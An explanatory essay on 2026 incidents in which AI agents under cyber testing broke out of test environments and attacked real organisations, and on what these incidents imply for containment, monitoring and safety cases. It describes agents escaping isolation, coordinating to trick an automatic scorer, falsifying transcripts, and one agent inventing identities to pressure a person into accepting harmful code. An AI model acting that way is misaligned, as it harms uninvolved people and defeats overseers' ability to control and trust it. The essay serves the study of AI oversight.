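Companies and governments test whether AI models could carry out cyberattacks. To find out what a model can do, they often switch off the safeguards that apply to ordinary users, and they rely on the test environment to keep the model away from real targets. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute each reported that agents had acted against real people or organisations during tests.

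The largest incident took place in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI says it had intended to keep the agents off the public internet. They could still use an internal service for installing software, and they got out through it. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, a week after it ended.

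The agents could also communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Of 533 agents already using the message board well before the attack, over 90 per cent joined quickly.

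METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they thought it would help and were inclined to assist one another. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, so METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it says are often unreliable.

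OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that a review of 141,006 runs found six in which a model had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. The test network was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that helped run the tests, so the models had not needed to force a way out. Anthropic had believed the network was closed and had told the models so.

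The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber test in which the Institute deliberately gave seven models internet access, expecting them to use it for things such as downloading tools. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to pressure someone into accepting harmful code, but that person refused. The Institute found no evidence of real-world harm, and no agent tried to break out of the test environment into the Institute's other systems.

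Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions outside the assigned task, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These figures are not reliable rates because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and reused accounts that others had left behind.

### Was it the barrier or the disposition?

We can misjudge a confined agent by believing it lacks an option it actually has, or by thinking it harmless because we have never seen what it does when it has the option. The incidents provide evidence of both mistakes, but more of one than the other.

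Anthropic's case is the simplest example of a mistaken belief about a barrier, because there was no barrier. OpenAI was wrong about its barrier because it underestimated the agents. The barrier might have held a less capable model, but these agents found weaknesses that nobody at the company knew about. The Institute's case provides no evidence of a mistaken belief, since its network was open by design.

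Anthropic's best evidence of a hidden disposition comes from Opus 4.7, the oldest of its three models. In four runs, it attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In each run it eventually recognised that the company's system was real, but that did not make it stop. A properly closed test would have contained no real company, so nobody could have seen how the model responded to finding one. The evidence is imperfect because in two of the runs the model decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

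For most of the time, Anthropic's models believed that their targets were simulated. An actor who fires a loaded gun that she believes is a prop does not show that she is willing to kill. Mythos 5 is harder to judge because it noted early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation and went ahead, and harmful code ran on 15 real systems. It may have been honestly mistaken, or accepted poor reasons because they allowed it to finish the task. Anthropic's third model, an internal research model, stopped after concluding that its target was real, but it had already broken in.

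The Institute's case is better evidence about disposition than about barriers. Its testers hadn't told the models to leave real people alone, because they didn't think models with safety training needed to be told. They had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models became more capable. The earlier models' good conduct was therefore a poor guide to what newer ones would do with the same access. The Institute still cannot say when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

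OpenAI's agents had shown a disposition to get around restrictions before they found a way out. In May, during training, an agent that could not reach the files it needed tried to get around the block, and by 26 May other agents had succeeded. In late June, agents gained administrator access to the internal software service. Security staff traced an alert on 27 June to a cyber test and advised that the test did not have to stop. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes these events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see at the time how significant the communication between agents was.

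OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour. An agent could still receive credit when it completed a task by probing systems it should have left alone, and such probing became more common during one training run. Training can therefore strengthen a disposition even if people believe the environment contains nothing the agent could harm.

### A disposition can depend on the setting

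After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model would break into systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, this tendency could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the same model ran with the software and instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. Its conduct in the bare test environment would therefore have been a poor estimate of its conduct in the product. An assessor needs a separate estimate for each setting, as with the two boxes on the HCR-20 sheet.

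An agent's behaviour depends on its task as well as its instructions. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent) in OpenAI's test, and some may have been impossible. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. Agents with a task they could complete had less reason to look for another way. Some of the Institute's agents also wrongly believed that no permitted solution existed, although others misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. A model that behaves well on easy tasks might therefore still try to cheat on a hard one.

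Nobody has established whether OpenAI's agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, and METR's investigation did not cover that question. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to ask it about any serious incident. They would need to run the model in other settings to answer it, because the transcripts record only what the model did in one.

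We know about these incidents because something went wrong. They show that barriers can fail and that models can misuse options they unexpectedly have, but not how often. In the Institute's test, 112 of the 122 runs contained no such action. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 don't measure how willing its models are to attack real systems, because the models may never have come across one in most of the other runs. *Prediction of violent crime on discharge from secure psychiatric hospitals* (Wolf, Fanshawe and colleagues, 2018) had a better basis for estimating risk, because it started with everyone discharged from Swedish secure hospitals between 1992 and 2013, whether or not they offended again. A comparable study of AI models would have to count every occasion on which a model could have done harm, including those on which it did none.

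### Permissions or capabilities?

There are two common ways to decide how strict an AI system's safeguards should be. One is to look at what people allow the system to do and how much it does without their approval. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues took this approach in 2025 when they argued that nobody should develop fully autonomous AI agents, because the risks to people increase as users give up more control. Other researchers have proposed levels of operational autonomy that can also help decide how strict safeguards should be.

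The alternative is to ask what the model could do if its limits failed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, ties safeguards to capabilities that could lead to severe harm, such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that early evidence suggested Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the framework's Critical level for cyber capability. OpenAI cites this evidence and the Hugging Face incident as reasons to strengthen its safeguards throughout training.

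The July incident shows the weakness of judging risk from permissions. The agents were allowed to do little except work on their tasks and install software, so a list of their permissions would have made them look fairly safe. A rule about operational autonomy would have worked better, because the agents worked for long periods without anyone approving their steps. But it would have given the same rating to a much weaker model that worked just as long in the same environment and could not have escaped.

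Permissions are a better guide to risk than capability when people trust a simple system with a lot. A program that pays invoices needs checks because it can move money, even if it could never get past a barrier. Permissions are also easier to establish, because an inspector can read a list of what a system may do. Finding out what a model is capable of requires tests, and all three incidents happened during such tests. Safeguards based on capability can also be expensive if they apply to a powerful model that only sorts library records.

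In the three-factor calculation of risk, permissions determine which options the operators try to close. Capability affects how likely the operators are to succeed and how much damage would follow if they failed. Judging risk by permissions alone assumes that the limits will hold. That assumption may be close enough to the truth for a weak model, but it needs checking for a model that can find unknown flaws in software.

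### Safety cases

A developer can put these considerations together in a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers have long used them in industries where accidents can kill people. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes several arguments an AI developer might make, including that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that its controls are strong enough to prevent one, or that the model can be trusted even though it is able to cause one. The July incident undermined an argument about controls, and controls can fail without any change in the model.

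On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model receives rewards for its results. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains that they cover alignment training and monitoring as well as containment. Developers should avoid rewarding cheating, keep models in secure environments, and watch them so that someone can stop a dangerous run. They should also track whether models recognise when they are being tested, since good conduct is weaker evidence if a model knows it is being watched. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation. The guidelines do not cover how people use a model after training.

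Several safeguards are much better than one if they fail independently. Suppose a test environment lets an agent out in 1 run in 100, and a monitor misses 1 escape in 10. If the failures are independent, an agent escapes unnoticed in 1 run in 1,000. But if an agent that gets out can also alter the records that the monitor reads, the rate rises towards 1 in 100. This is a realistic worry. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, although the cases it noticed were small trials. The September guidelines recommend storing transcripts where agents cannot change them.

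OpenAI has since reported some evidence that its monitoring works. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the company replayed the records of the July incident through its new system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is a fairly weak test, because OpenAI already knew what had happened when it built the system. A training run in September offers better evidence, because nobody had planned the failure. A model reached the live internet, the system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. However, the environment had again been more open than its operators believed.

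OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that the July incident showed why the company should not rely on isolation alone. OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and product controls after release, when the model has more access. It therefore has to judge a model's disposition before giving it that access, and much of its evidence will come from how the model behaved without it.
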